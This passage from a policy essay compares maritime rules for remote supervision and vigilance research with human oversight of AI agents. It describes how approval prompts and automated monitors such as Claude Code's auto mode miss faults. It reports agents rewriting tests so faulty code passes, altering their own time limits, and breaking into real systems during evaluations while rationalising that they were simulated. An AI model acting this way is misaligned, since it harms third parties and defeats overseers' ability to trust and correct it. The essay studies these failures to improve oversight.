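| Response to a lost link (17.2.9) | Permission that expires unless the supervisor renews it | Well, if the agent can stop safely |
| Fallback state (8.4) | A pause, or a return to the last working version | Not at all for some tasks |
| Handover (18.2.5) | A lock that lets only one named person give instructions | Well |
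| Records (9.10) | A log that the agent cannot edit | Well for what it did, less well for why |
| Several ships (5.9.4, 6.4.2) | A joint watch plan, with a review when the number of agents grows | Partly, because no authority has to approve it |

Software's clearest advantage over a ship is its ability to pause. A ship keeps moving while its master reads the alert, but many agents can wait until morning with no harm except delay. If the task can wait, "ample time" is easy to provide.

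Operating limits are harder to copy. A ship's designers can state the wind speed at which its systems become unreliable, but it is hard to see what a company would measure to find out that an agent has misunderstood its instructions. In the warehouse case, the agent had permission to edit the tests and send out updates, so nothing it did overnight would have triggered a permissions alarm. A company can limit particular actions, such as changing a test, but only those it has thought of.

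An independent override matters even more for agents than for ships, because an agent may be able to change its own controls, while an ordinary autopilot cannot rewrite its off switch. Sakana AI's agent, for instance, tried to change the time limit on its own experiments. The stop control therefore has to be somewhere the agent cannot change, such as in the account that grants it access. Even then, it may halt only the agent. If the agent has already sent an update to 200 warehouses or started other programs, those will keep running unless the company can stop them too.

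The rules for watching several ships from one centre are based on the assumption that a fleet grows slowly. Adding a ship requires surveys and certificates, which give the flag state a chance to ask who will watch it. An engineer can start a twentieth AI agent in seconds, and nobody outside the company will ask who will watch it. An agent may also start other agents, so a watch plan would have to count those too.

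The largest gap is that some agents may have no safe state to fall back to. An agent drafting a report can just stop. The company could have set the cooling software to return automatically to its previous version as soon as the temperature readings went stale, which might have saved the food. But an agent halfway through moving customer records between two databases may have no safe place to stop, because some records may be incomplete in both. An agent holding off an attack on a company's network could let the attackers in by pausing. Others do their harm before anyone thinks of stopping them, for example by emailing the wrong price to a thousand customers.

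The code does not fully solve this problem for ships either, but it requires the company to choose a fallback state before the ship sails. A company could likewise choose a fallback state for each task before an agent starts it. If the company cannot find a safe stopping point, it could split the task into reversible steps or have someone watch until the agent finishes.

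## How well people keep watch over automation

Watching an agent until it finishes helps only if the watcher notices a fault and acts in time. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how well people do this. Most of their experiments used flashing lights, clocks or simulated ships, and the ones most like remote supervision had the fewest participants.

### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 Britain's Royal Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. He built a clock whose pointer moved one step at a time but occasionally jumped two. People watched it for up to two hours and reported the double jumps. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and more slowly after that. This decline in people's ability to notice rare events during long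 passive monitoring is called the vigilance decrement. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call it one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although researchers still disagree about its cause.

Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a half-hour break, feedback on performance, or even a telephone call could reduce or remove it. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

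That last result makes a duty to keep watch harder to draft. In the Ariadne case, the U.S. Supreme Court demanded "sleepless vigilance" from lookouts. Such a rule can still influence shipowners, who can hire more lookouts and relieve them more often, but it probably does little to keep a lookout attentive when he is already two hours into his watch.

### Missing a signal, or not reporting it

A person who catches fewer faults late in a watch may be finding it harder to tell faults from normal operation, may have become more reluctant to report anything doubtful, or may have stopped looking. Researchers try to separate these explanations by counting false alarms as well as correct reports. If both fall, the watcher has probably become more reluctant to report. If only correct reports fall, the watcher has probably lost some of the ability to tell faults from normal operation, which psychologists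 call sensitivity.

Early experiments had conflicting results. In the 1960s Broadbent and Gregory found that people only became more cautious, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a real loss of sensitivity. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 42 studies covering 138 conditions, and sensitivity fell in the vast majority of them. The average fall was 0.71, measured against the ordinary variation in people's scores. It was smaller, at 0.47, in the 30 conditions where people judged letters or digits that appeared in quick succession and had everything they needed for the judgment in front of them. Those conditions are perhaps the nearest match to reading an agent's log.

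Klein and Feltmate don't think this settles the matter, because many of the studies recorded very few false alarms, which makes sensitivity hard to estimate. Someone who daydreams for a minute also makes no reports, right or wrong, and in the statistics this looks much like caution combined with a loss of sensitivity.

The remedy depends on why watchers fail to raise the alarm. If they grow cautious about raising it, a standing order to call whenever in doubt should help, but it won't if they aren't looking. The master of the fish carrier Kanawaka failed to give his deckhand such an order.

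Laboratory watches also differ from real ones in ways that could make real supervisors do better or worse. In some of the classic experiments about 30 targets appeared every hour, whereas an agent's supervisor may wait weeks for a serious fault. When other researchers varied the share of trials containing a target from 2 to 36 per cent, people missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rarer. Real supervisors could therefore do worse than Mackworth's volunteers.

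But most laboratory targets appear only briefly. Broadbent later concluded that detection does not decline when the signal stays in view. The altered test in the warehouse case stayed in the log all night, so the engineer had hours to find it, though only twenty minutes to find it in time to save the food. To a person reading thousands of lines as they scroll past, however, one line is more like a brief laboratory target. An alert that stays on the screen until somebody deals with it would avoid much of the problem.

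### Trusting a machine too much and too little

Noticing a fault is even harder when the automation indicates that everything is normal. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground off Nantucket after her crew had relied for more than a day on a position display that had lost its satellite signal. Nobody cross-checked the position, which seems baffling to an outsider, but the display had given the crew no obvious reason to doubt it. *On Your Watch* retells the events from the crew's side, on the principle that saying what people should have done does not explain why they acted as they did.

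The opposite fault also exists. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion, and it means rejecting a machine's advice even when the advice is good. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, found evidence of this in a large experiment on hiring and lending. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe how it worked:

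1. In Italy and Germany, 528 people played the part of applicants. They added up numbers against the clock, and decided how much of a loan to pay back.
2. The researchers trained AI models to predict who would do well, using age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent.
3. Next, 1,411 professionals from banking and human resources each chose between the two applicants in 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.
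4. About a third of the professionals had no AI advice, a third had advice from the "fair" version, and a third had advice from the generic version, with a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one.

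Ignoring the AI's advice cost bankers money. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) report in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* that bankers with the generic AI got back an average of 109.8 units from a loan of 100, compared with 109.1 for those with no AI. Following the AI every time would have returned 119.8. The true gain from following it was probably smaller, because the researchers had trained the models on the same applicants that the professionals were choosing between.

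The generic AI's bias still influenced the choices. Professionals without an AI tended to favour women, but those with the generic AI tended to choose against women and Italians. People gained almost nothing from the useful part of the advice and absorbed some of the harmful part, which is close to the worst combination for oversight. The warning did not prevent this, much as Mackworth's urging had not kept people alert.

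The experiment has limits as evidence about AI agents. The professionals made a dozen choices from profiles with little information and never learned whether they had chosen well. Choosing between applicants is also more like approving an agent's next step than watching it run. Still, the experiment is one of the few large ones to use people who do such work for a living, and it gives little support to the idea that having a person check each decision will catch a machine's errors.

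The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants. They put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. An engineer whose employer is waiting for an update may feel the same pressure, and would need to know beforehand what entitles her to stop it.

### The minutes before a person can take over

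A supervisor who notices the fault still has to work out what is happening before they can respond usefully. In 2018 a self-driving car in the United States struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. According to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its driver 0.2 seconds before the impact. Nobody can take over in 0.2 seconds, so an alert that late is useless unless the driver was already watching the road.

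Even people who are already at the controls can need 20 seconds or more to take over. To find out how long someone who is elsewhere needs, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 ships' masters about calls from their officers, and published the results in 2025 in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*. They treated an ordinary ship as if it were autonomous because, from the master's point of view, it runs by itself until an officer calls.

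The masters estimated that they needed an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes on a routine call, to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. For their most stressful call, they recalled needing 3.1 minutes and having 8.1. More experienced masters were no faster.

On these averages a master has about five minutes to spare, but averages are a poor basis for a safety rule. The slowest emergency estimate was ten minutes, longer than the average time available in the most stressful cases. The estimates are also recollections from people whose calls presumably ended well enough for them to answer a survey. Wróbel and colleagues say the sample is hardly representative.

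In 27 of the survey's 37 most stressful cases, the masters thought that the officer on the bridge had handed over effectively. They thought the bridge's alarms and messages were effective in only 18, and in 11 they called the alarms ineffective. A remote operator already at his desk would not have to get to the bridge, but if nobody is on board, he has no officer to tell him what has happened. The engineer at the warehouse company would also have had nobody to tell her if an alert had woken her at 1.40. Twenty minutes would have been ample by the masters' figures, provided that the alert showed her which test had changed and what the agent was about to do.

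### One ship or three

Researchers have tested remote ship operators in simulators, mostly in very small groups. In the MUNIN project, a European study of uncrewed ships, four master mariners and a ship's engineer worked through scenarios at a simulated shore station. Five people are enough to find design problems, which was the purpose of the trials, but too few to show how often operators miss something.

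In *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks*, Man and colleagues (2018) added a remote-control prototype to a full ship's bridge system and asked six people to supervise simulated cargo ships from it. They measured how well the participants performed and understood the situation. They concluded that even if every technical component were reliable, human problems could remain, including limits on what an operator can perceive through the equipment. An operator with the same instruments as a ship's officer may therefore not have the same understanding of the situation.

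Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, ran a more systematic test with 32 people, some of them trained navigators and others video gamers. Each participant dealt with two critical events. In one, the automation detected the danger and handed over control. In the other, the participant had to spot the danger and take over without being asked. The researchers also varied four conditions:

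| Condition | Settings compared | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ships | One or three | Worse with three |
| Time available to act | 60 seconds or 20 | Worse with 20 |
| Software that supports the operator's decisions | Present or absent | Worse without it |
| Passive monitoring beforehand | 5 minutes or 30 | Affected boredom, with only minor effects on performance |

The result for three ships supports an automatic review whenever a remote centre adds a ship. The MASS Code does not require such a review. The experiment doesn't show where the drop begins or how steep it is, so it cannot justify a fixed maximum of two ships or ten agents. It does suggest that a supervisor watching several systems needs more warning before each intervention but will often have less, because two systems may need help at once.

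The small effect of half an hour's monitoring may be good news, but half an hour is only an eighth of a four-hour watch, and the participants presumably expected something to happen because they were in an experiment. With 32 participants, two skill groups and five two-way comparisons, the study also had very few people in any one combination of conditions. It therefore gives a fair idea of the direction of each effect but is a much weaker guide to how a bored operator copes with three ships and 20 seconds.

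### What slows the decline

Rest has the longest record as a way to help people keep watch. Mackworth found that shorter working periods, as well as breaks and feedback, improved detection, and that amphetamines did so for a short time, as Noyes recounts in a short history of the subject. In a later experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched a clock like Mackworth's while also pressing a button whenever a light flashed. Those who worked without interruption caught fewer targets over time, but the decline was much smaller for those who had a 30-second interruption every five minutes.

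A break has to be long enough or different enough from the task to help, however. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) gave all 595 students a ten-second pause about every minute and a half during a nine-minute test. Performance still declined among students who got only the pauses.

The same experiment gives good evidence that feedback helps. The students had to press a key whenever a zero, rather than a D or a backward D, flashed up for a twenty-fifth of a second. During each pause, about half of them saw their accuracy score for the previous stretch. Sensitivity fell by 0.03 per stretch in this group and by 0.17 in the other. The watch lasted only nine minutes and one character in six was a target, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a night shift. Most earlier studies also found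 that feedback helps, although several found no benefit.

Feedback requires somebody to know the right answers. The researchers knew where every zero was, but nobody knows what an agent's supervisor has missed until the damage appears. A company could provide feedback by planting harmless faults, such as a fake record of an altered test in a copy of the log, and telling the supervisor afterwards how many she caught. Planted faults would also make targets less rare, which should help even without the feedback. This argument is indirect because it rests on short laboratory tasks. Planting faults can also backfire if a supervisor mistakes a real fault for a planted one, so she should have to respond to both in the same way.

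There is less evidence for giving the watcher a second task. The people who pressed a button for each light already had one, and their performance still declined without interruptions. A task that makes the watcher think about the system, such as predicting the agent's next change before seeing it, might work better than pressing a button, but it would also take attention away from the log.

In the light-and-clock experiment, people detected the most targets and raised the fewest false alarms when they were also responding quickly to the lights. If the bridge alarm recorded how quickly an officer pressed its reset button, it might warn the master of fading attention well before the officer fell asleep.

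### What a remote operator has to learn

Training seems to raise performance overall without stopping its decline over time. Robison and colleagues describe a study in which soldiers learned to spot roadside bombs, some with feedback. Those given feedback did better in a later test without it, but their detection still fell as the test went on.

Authorities in Britain and the European Union have begun to define what people who operate ships from shore should be able to do. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Training Descriptor* (2025) sets out a course of at least 40 hours, followed by at least 120 hours of real watchkeeping at a remote centre over at least 15 days. People who will manage operations then take another 40-hour course, with updated training every five years. Candidates must already hold a recognised maritime certificate.

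An agent's supervisor would need some of the management-level skills in the British *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework* just as much as a remote operator does. An operator should promptly notice when a sensor's output is unreliable, and recognise when automated sensors are supplying only "scanty information", the phrase from Rule 7. The operator should also know the limits of the autonomous systems, step in when those systems exceed safe limits, and manage a transfer of control, including one that fails halfway.

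*Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres* (Jung, Harre and colleagues, 2023), written for the EU's maritime safety agency, contains a similar but non-binding list. Every navigator should be able to keep a safe remote watch and stay aware of the situation through the screens. The senior navigator's job includes spotting when an operator has too much to do and reducing the load. This division is sensible because an overloaded person is badly placed to notice the overload. A company running twenty agents should likewise not rely on the engineer watching them to say when she can't keep up.

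These lists describe the right skills, but operators may not be tested on them under the right conditions. The British framework lets an operator demonstrate most management skills, including stepping in when automation fails, through any one of several routes, such as a simulator or an examination. A candidate could presumably pass while fresh and expecting trouble, whereas the laboratory evidence suggests testing candidates at the end of a long, uneventful watch.

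The requirement for a maritime certificate is also open to question, since neither the navigators nor the gamers did better in the experiment by Veitch and colleagues. But two short simulated emergencies are weak grounds for dropping it, because they hardly test whether someone can judge the weather, apply the collision rules or talk to a pilot. The British scheme's requirement for hours of supervised practice on the actual system seems easier to defend, and easier to copy for AI agents, where no equivalent of a maritime certificate exists.

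### Whether a law can demand a continuous watch

Some would conclude from this evidence that no law should require continuous human supervision, because people cannot provide it. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people found it hard to stay attentive without making mistakes throughout Mackworth's tests, which ran for more than two hours. A law requiring supervision that people cannot provide would not make anyone safer, and its main effect might be to give others someone to blame.

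This is a good argument against asking one engineer to read a log from six in the evening until eight in the morning. It is a weaker argument against continuous supervision in general, because watchers can work in relays, as lookouts do. A watch also still has some value despite the decrement, since Mackworth's volunteers lost only about a tenth of their accuracy in half an hour.

If two engineers watch one agent in half-hour relays through an eight-hour night, the company pays for two night shifts, and at each of the fifteen handovers one of them can forget to mention something. Even half an hour isn't a safe length, as the students' detection got worse within nine minutes. For most tasks, a company would sensibly decide that the agent wasn't worth the trouble or that it could wait until morning for approval.

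Continuous watching makes more sense for short periods when an agent is doing something dangerous, such as the ten minutes in which it changes live cooling systems. The supervisor then knows what could go wrong and when her watch will end, and she can give the agent her full attention. Half an hour's monitoring had a small effect in the ship simulator, which gives this some support, although 32 people are too few to base a law on.

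Tests can show a legislature how well a particular form of human oversight works. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the EU's draft AI Act, proposed testing human oversight and not relying on it where it fails to prevent harm or makes matters worse. A company could plant faults and record how many its supervisors catch and how quickly, both early and late in the shift.

Tests with planted faults are better at showing that a supervisor watches poorly than that she watches well. A supervisor who catches all ten planted faults might still miss as many as a quarter of faults in the long run, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If she misses seven of the ten, the company has enough evidence to stop counting her as a safeguard, and should either change the watch or restrict what the agent can do during it.

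## How AI agents are supervised now and what supervisors miss

The people in those experiments watched a clock, a stream of letters or a simulated ship. Someone supervising an AI agent has more choice, because she can approve its actions one at a time, follow the work as it happens, interrupt it, check the result afterwards, or have another AI system do the checking and alert her. Each method shows her something different and lets different mistakes through. Researchers have only recently begun to study how people use these methods at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, points out that most earlier research was conceptual or relied on artificial tasks.

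### Approving each action

By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows the user a command or file edit and waits for them to accept or refuse it before going ahead. In principle this is very strict supervision, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accept 93 per cent of the requests and over time stop paying close attention to what they approve.

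The 93 per cent acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If nearly all the requests were harmless, a careful user would also accept nearly all of them. Judging whether users are careful requires knowing how many of the bad requests they accept, which Anthropic does not report.

A request also shows one step with little of its history. If the agent in the warehouse case had asked at 1.40 a.m. to change a line in a test, the engineer might well have agreed, because programmers often change tests for good reasons. To object, she would have needed to know that the test had just failed and that the agent had not changed the faulty code. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers took shortcuts with coding agents, treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming that code was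 correct if it passed its tests. In the warehouse case, relying on the tests in this way would have ruined the food.

### Following the work and interrupting it

A user who watches an agent live typically sees a scrolling log of its commands and a plan that changes as it works. Passi and Singh complain that designers show whatever the system can easily produce, which may not be what a supervisor needs. For example, a log of an agent's exchanges with other programs does little to reveal that the agent has kept false information from one of them. The supervisor also has to work out what matters while the agent keeps working.

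A user who sees something wrong can stop the agent, type a correction and let it continue. Users also interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

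Agents also stop on their own to ask questions, and Claude Code does this more often than people interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), and only 11 per cent of stops were to get approval before acting. These stops are useful, but they depend on the agent registering some doubt, so an agent that does not identify rewriting a test as unusual will not ask about it.

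### Reviewing the work afterwards

Reviewing an agent's work after it finishes removes the time pressure, but the supervisor still has to read the log. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Magentic-One, a team of five agents, was asked which two American cities where presidents were born are furthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the 7,230-word log would take about half an hour to read. Most people would check the answer and skip the log. Asking the agent for an explanation is quicker, but Passi and Singh warn that such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

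### Letting software watch and call a person

Claude Code's auto mode hands the approvals to a second AI model. Reading files and editing files inside the project go ahead without a check. For riskier actions, such as most shell commands, the process is:

1. A fast filter looks at the user's messages and the agent's actions, and decides whether to block the next one. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it round.
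2. If the filter would block the action, the model considers it again with more careful reasoning.
3. If the answer is still no, the agent has to find a safer way to do the job.
4. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the software stops the agent and calls the user. If the agent is running without a screen on which to ask, the software ends the run.

Anthropic tried this on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own staff's sessions. The full process wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of them, or about 40, while the fast filter alone would have blocked about 850. But the full process also let through 17 per cent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, compared with 6.6 per cent for the filter alone. With only 52 cases, the full process's true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. Newer models may do better than the one Anthropic used in March.

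In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had consented to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite shared history.

Auto mode would probably not have saved the food. The altered test was a file inside the project, so the agent could have changed it without any check. The monitor would have checked the 2 a.m. update, and its default rules block releases to live systems. But the engineer had given the agent access to the release system for this job, and the monitor could easily have treated that access as consent.

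### Fruit flies in a computational biology laboratory

In fieldwork published in July 2026, Passi and Singh observed a team of biologists and computer scientists who test whether agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can do ordinary laboratory work by methods that scientists would accept. The team sets a task, runs an agent under fixed conditions without watching it continuously, and then examines the output and the log.

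One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group. Instead it used one fly's data for all the others. By luck, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the answer was within the permitted error, and checking only the answer would have missed the shortcut. The team found it only when they went through the agent's steps.

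Ryo, the lead researcher, showed Passi and Singh a quicker check on another task, in which the agent had to label a fly's leg as planted or swinging at each moment. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so he plotted their positions as two lines. If the lines don't alternate, something has already gone wrong. But the plot can hide an error of one video frame. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that moves data between them without allowing for this attaches every label to the wrong frame. The code runs without errors and the plot still looks plausible. Passi and Singh discuss this under real-time monitoring, although Ryo was checking the data rather than watching an agent at work.

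The team also argued about how much to tell an agent before it starts. With brief instructions, the agent had to work out the method itself and could make wrong assumptions. Detailed instructions risked giving away the solution, in which case success would be weak evidence of the agent's ability. Spelling out every step would also defeat the purpose of delegating. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with brief instructions. But even detailed instructions can only rule out mistakes someone has foreseen, and few people would think to forbid using one fly in place of all the rest.

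Passi and Singh studied one team and do not say how often each failure occurred. The team members were looking for faults and had reference answers to compare with the agent's. An office worker who wants a report by lunchtime will probably check less carefully, so ordinary supervision may well be worse.

### How long agents run and how often people step in

The best usage figures come from Anthropic, which analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. In Claude Code, the median stretch of work before the agent stopped was about 45 seconds. But the longest one in a thousand stretches grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

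Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose over roughly the same range, from 5 per cent of the agent's stretches of work to about 9 per cent. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving every step to intervening when something needs redirecting.

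That is plausible, but the figures also fit other explanations. Once a user switches off approvals, interrupting is the main way left to correct the agent, so interruptions could rise even if the user paid no more attention. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been different from the start than those who gave up. About 91 per cent of the experienced users' stretches had no interruption, which could mean either that the user watched and was satisfied or that the user was not watching.

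Agents that other companies had built on Claude were supervised less on harder work. Some form of human involvement was visible for 87 per cent of their actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Claude judged only 0.8 per cent of the actions irreversible, but in a sample of nearly a million, that is about 8,000 actions.

Agents have more power now than when Anthropic collected these figures. *How we contain Claude across products* (Anthropic, May 2026) reports that Claude routinely has enough access to take down an internal Anthropic service, an idea the company would have rejected out of hand a year earlier. Runs have also become much longer. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng, Najt and colleagues, 2026) describes how one researcher and dozens of agents took 11 days to write a 13-million-line, computer-checked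 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic published in September. To read every line as it appeared, the researcher would have had to read nearly 14 lines a second, day and night.

Nobody had to check each step of the proof, because the agents wrote it in Lean, a language in which a computer does that. According to Anthropic's technical report, people occasionally commented on priorities and offered encouragement, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. A person had to judge whether that line was right, because Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Most work has no checker this good. The closest equivalent at the warehouse company was its tests, which the agent could edit.

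In a later experiment, which Zhang and colleagues call a toy, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. Each worked in a sealed environment without internet access. Software checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions. The experiment shows that a company can replace human supervision with software when the task is harmless and the agents can't reach anything valuable. It is much weaker evidence that a company can do so when agents update live systems.

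### Break-ins that nobody saw

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills by having them break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. In four incidents in 2026, the models broke into real organisations' systems instead. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the test environments, had left the connection open.

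Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install Python software. The model needed an email address to open an account, and a phone number to get the email address. After trying and failing to find money for a phone number, it found a free email service that PyPI hadn't blocked and uploaded the package. Early on, it had written that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then concluded that the internet it was using was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. The package was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems.

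Anthropic and Irregular could have seen all of this in the run's log, from the search for money onwards. Each run in the four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so even a person who checked every few hours would have had several chances to notice something. Anthropic does not say how long the model spent preparing the upload, so it is unclear whether any of those chances would have come before it. PyPI's own security software removed the package.

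The signs were even plainer in a second case. Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking a fictional company that shared its name with a real one, and in four runs it attacked the real one. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs the model wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but this never made it stop. A supervisor could have understood that statement without knowing anything about hacking.

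Nobody read the records of these incidents for weeks or months. The earliest of the first three happened in April. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test, and had found all three incidents by the next day. The two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed the incidents either. A fourth incident, from January, went undetected until August because the first search had missed a set of records.

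The speed of the July search suggests that supervisors had missed the evidence because they had not looked for it, rather than because it was hard to find. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards. Similarly, the Ever Smart's plotting aid would have warned of the tanker if someone had been assigned to use it.

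Reading the log can also mislead a supervisor. In July, Anthropic accepted the models' written statements that they believed they were in a simulation, and attributed the incidents mainly to a faulty set-up. By September, it had tested how the models behaved when it changed the evidence they saw, and had decided that their reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue. It said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements. A supervisor who reads an agent's reasoning has the same problem, because the reasoning contains excuses as well as facts.

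These models had been instructed to hack something and lacked the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an office agent will do serious harm. They are better evidence of how well agents are supervised, because Anthropic left these records unread even though it knows more about its models than almost any deployer does.

In a third case, from Anthropic's internal log of agent errors, the user had far less time to step in. The user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and deleted those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on one machine. The user could have seen the list and then the delete command. Anthropic gives no times, but such a command usually finishes within seconds, so only a check before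 it ran would have been much use, and reading the agent's log the next morning would only have shown which branches had been deleted.

### Whether agents wear down their supervisors

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervision will get worse because working with agents weakens the abilities it depends on. They start from an observation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator has to take over in the rare, difficult cases that the machine cannot handle. With AI agents, they fear that training could make this worse:

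1. A tired or unpractised supervisor approves plans because they read well.
2. The developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains the agent on them.
3. The agent learns to produce confident, simplified summaries that are easy to skim.
4. The supervisor, with less to catch her attention, checks even less.

No developer has to intend this. It can happen whenever approval stops being a good measure of whether an action was right.

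Decades of research on automation and laboratory work on attention support Bainbridge's point. The evidence that AI agents in particular erode skill is weaker. Some of it comes from people writing essays with chatbots, and some from developers' own accounts of losing touch with their code. Neither shows that long-term users catch fewer of an agent's mistakes. The training loop is a hypothesis, which Mitchell and colleagues label "potential". Anthropic's usage figures don't obviously fit the theory. If people were becoming less engaged in supervision, they should interrupt less with experience, but they interrupted more. However, a count of interruptions can't show whether they were good ones.

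Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that authorising an agent's actions is much harder to keep up with than judging search results, and that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. Their remedies include having supervisors write down their own view before they see the agent's, having them do some of the work unaided to stay in practice, and not letting anyone who benefits from an agent's output approve it. They also suggest that employers could check whether reviews are getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same, but admit that this is a form of workplace surveillance.

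Software could keep watch instead, and it doesn't get tired. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched 481 million records of its models' work. A person who spent a minute on each would need more than 900 years. Software picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found all four known incidents and no others as serious. Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught the break-ins. Its new live monitors, which block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably, and those in auto mode would have stopped two of the three main incidents. But Anthropic already knew what it was looking for, so these results probably overstate how well the monitors work.

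Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the PyPI case because it judged from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. Automated monitors can evidently have something like automation bias too. Auto mode avoids this problem by hiding the agent's reasoning from its monitor. But a monitor built on a model similar to the agent's may still share the agent's blind spots.

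Someone also has to act on the alarm. When Anthropic's monitors flagged faulty training environments, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use for longer than they should have. Mitchell and colleagues accept some automated monitoring, since they suggest "guardian agents" that would watch for signs of a failing supervisor and alert or help her. Their argument may even apply most strongly where the monitors are good. A supervisor whom auto mode alerts only after three refusals in a row may have seen none of the run until then, and may not have done the work herself for months.

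Agents now produce so much work that a company relying only on human reviewers would miss nearly everything. Automated monitors should do most of the checking, but that leaves people with the hardest decisions. If a monitor is going to wake the engineer at the warehouse company at 1.40 a.m., she should have released a few cooling updates by hand that month to stay in practice.

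## What existing law asks of people who supervise AI systems

For now, the engineer's employer decides whether she stays in practice. The EU has passed rules on human oversight that will apply from late 2027, Singapore has published guidance, and California considered requiring constant human supervision. German road law already has a rule for supervising driverless vehicles. The table compares all four.

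| | Who must watch | What they must be able to see | How often | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, high-risk systems** | People whom the deployer assigns, with competence, training, authority and support | Enough to understand the system's limits and detect faults | No interval; in proportion to the risk | Override the output, or halt the system in a safe state |
| **Singapore, law of negligence** | Anyone who controls part of the system, as far as is reasonable | Not fixed | Not fixed | Not fixed |
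| **California's SB 833, not enacted** | A person, under a mechanism that a trained state employee runs | The system's operations in real time | Throughout | Approval before each action, with an exception |
| **German road law** | A technical supervisor | The data that the vehicle sends with a request | When the vehicle calls | Switch off the automated driving, or refuse a manoeuvre |

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

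The AI Act's oversight duties cover "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or keeps transport infrastructure safe. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer.

Article 14 is mainly about the provider's design. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those on watch must be able to:

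- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect faults and unexpected behaviour
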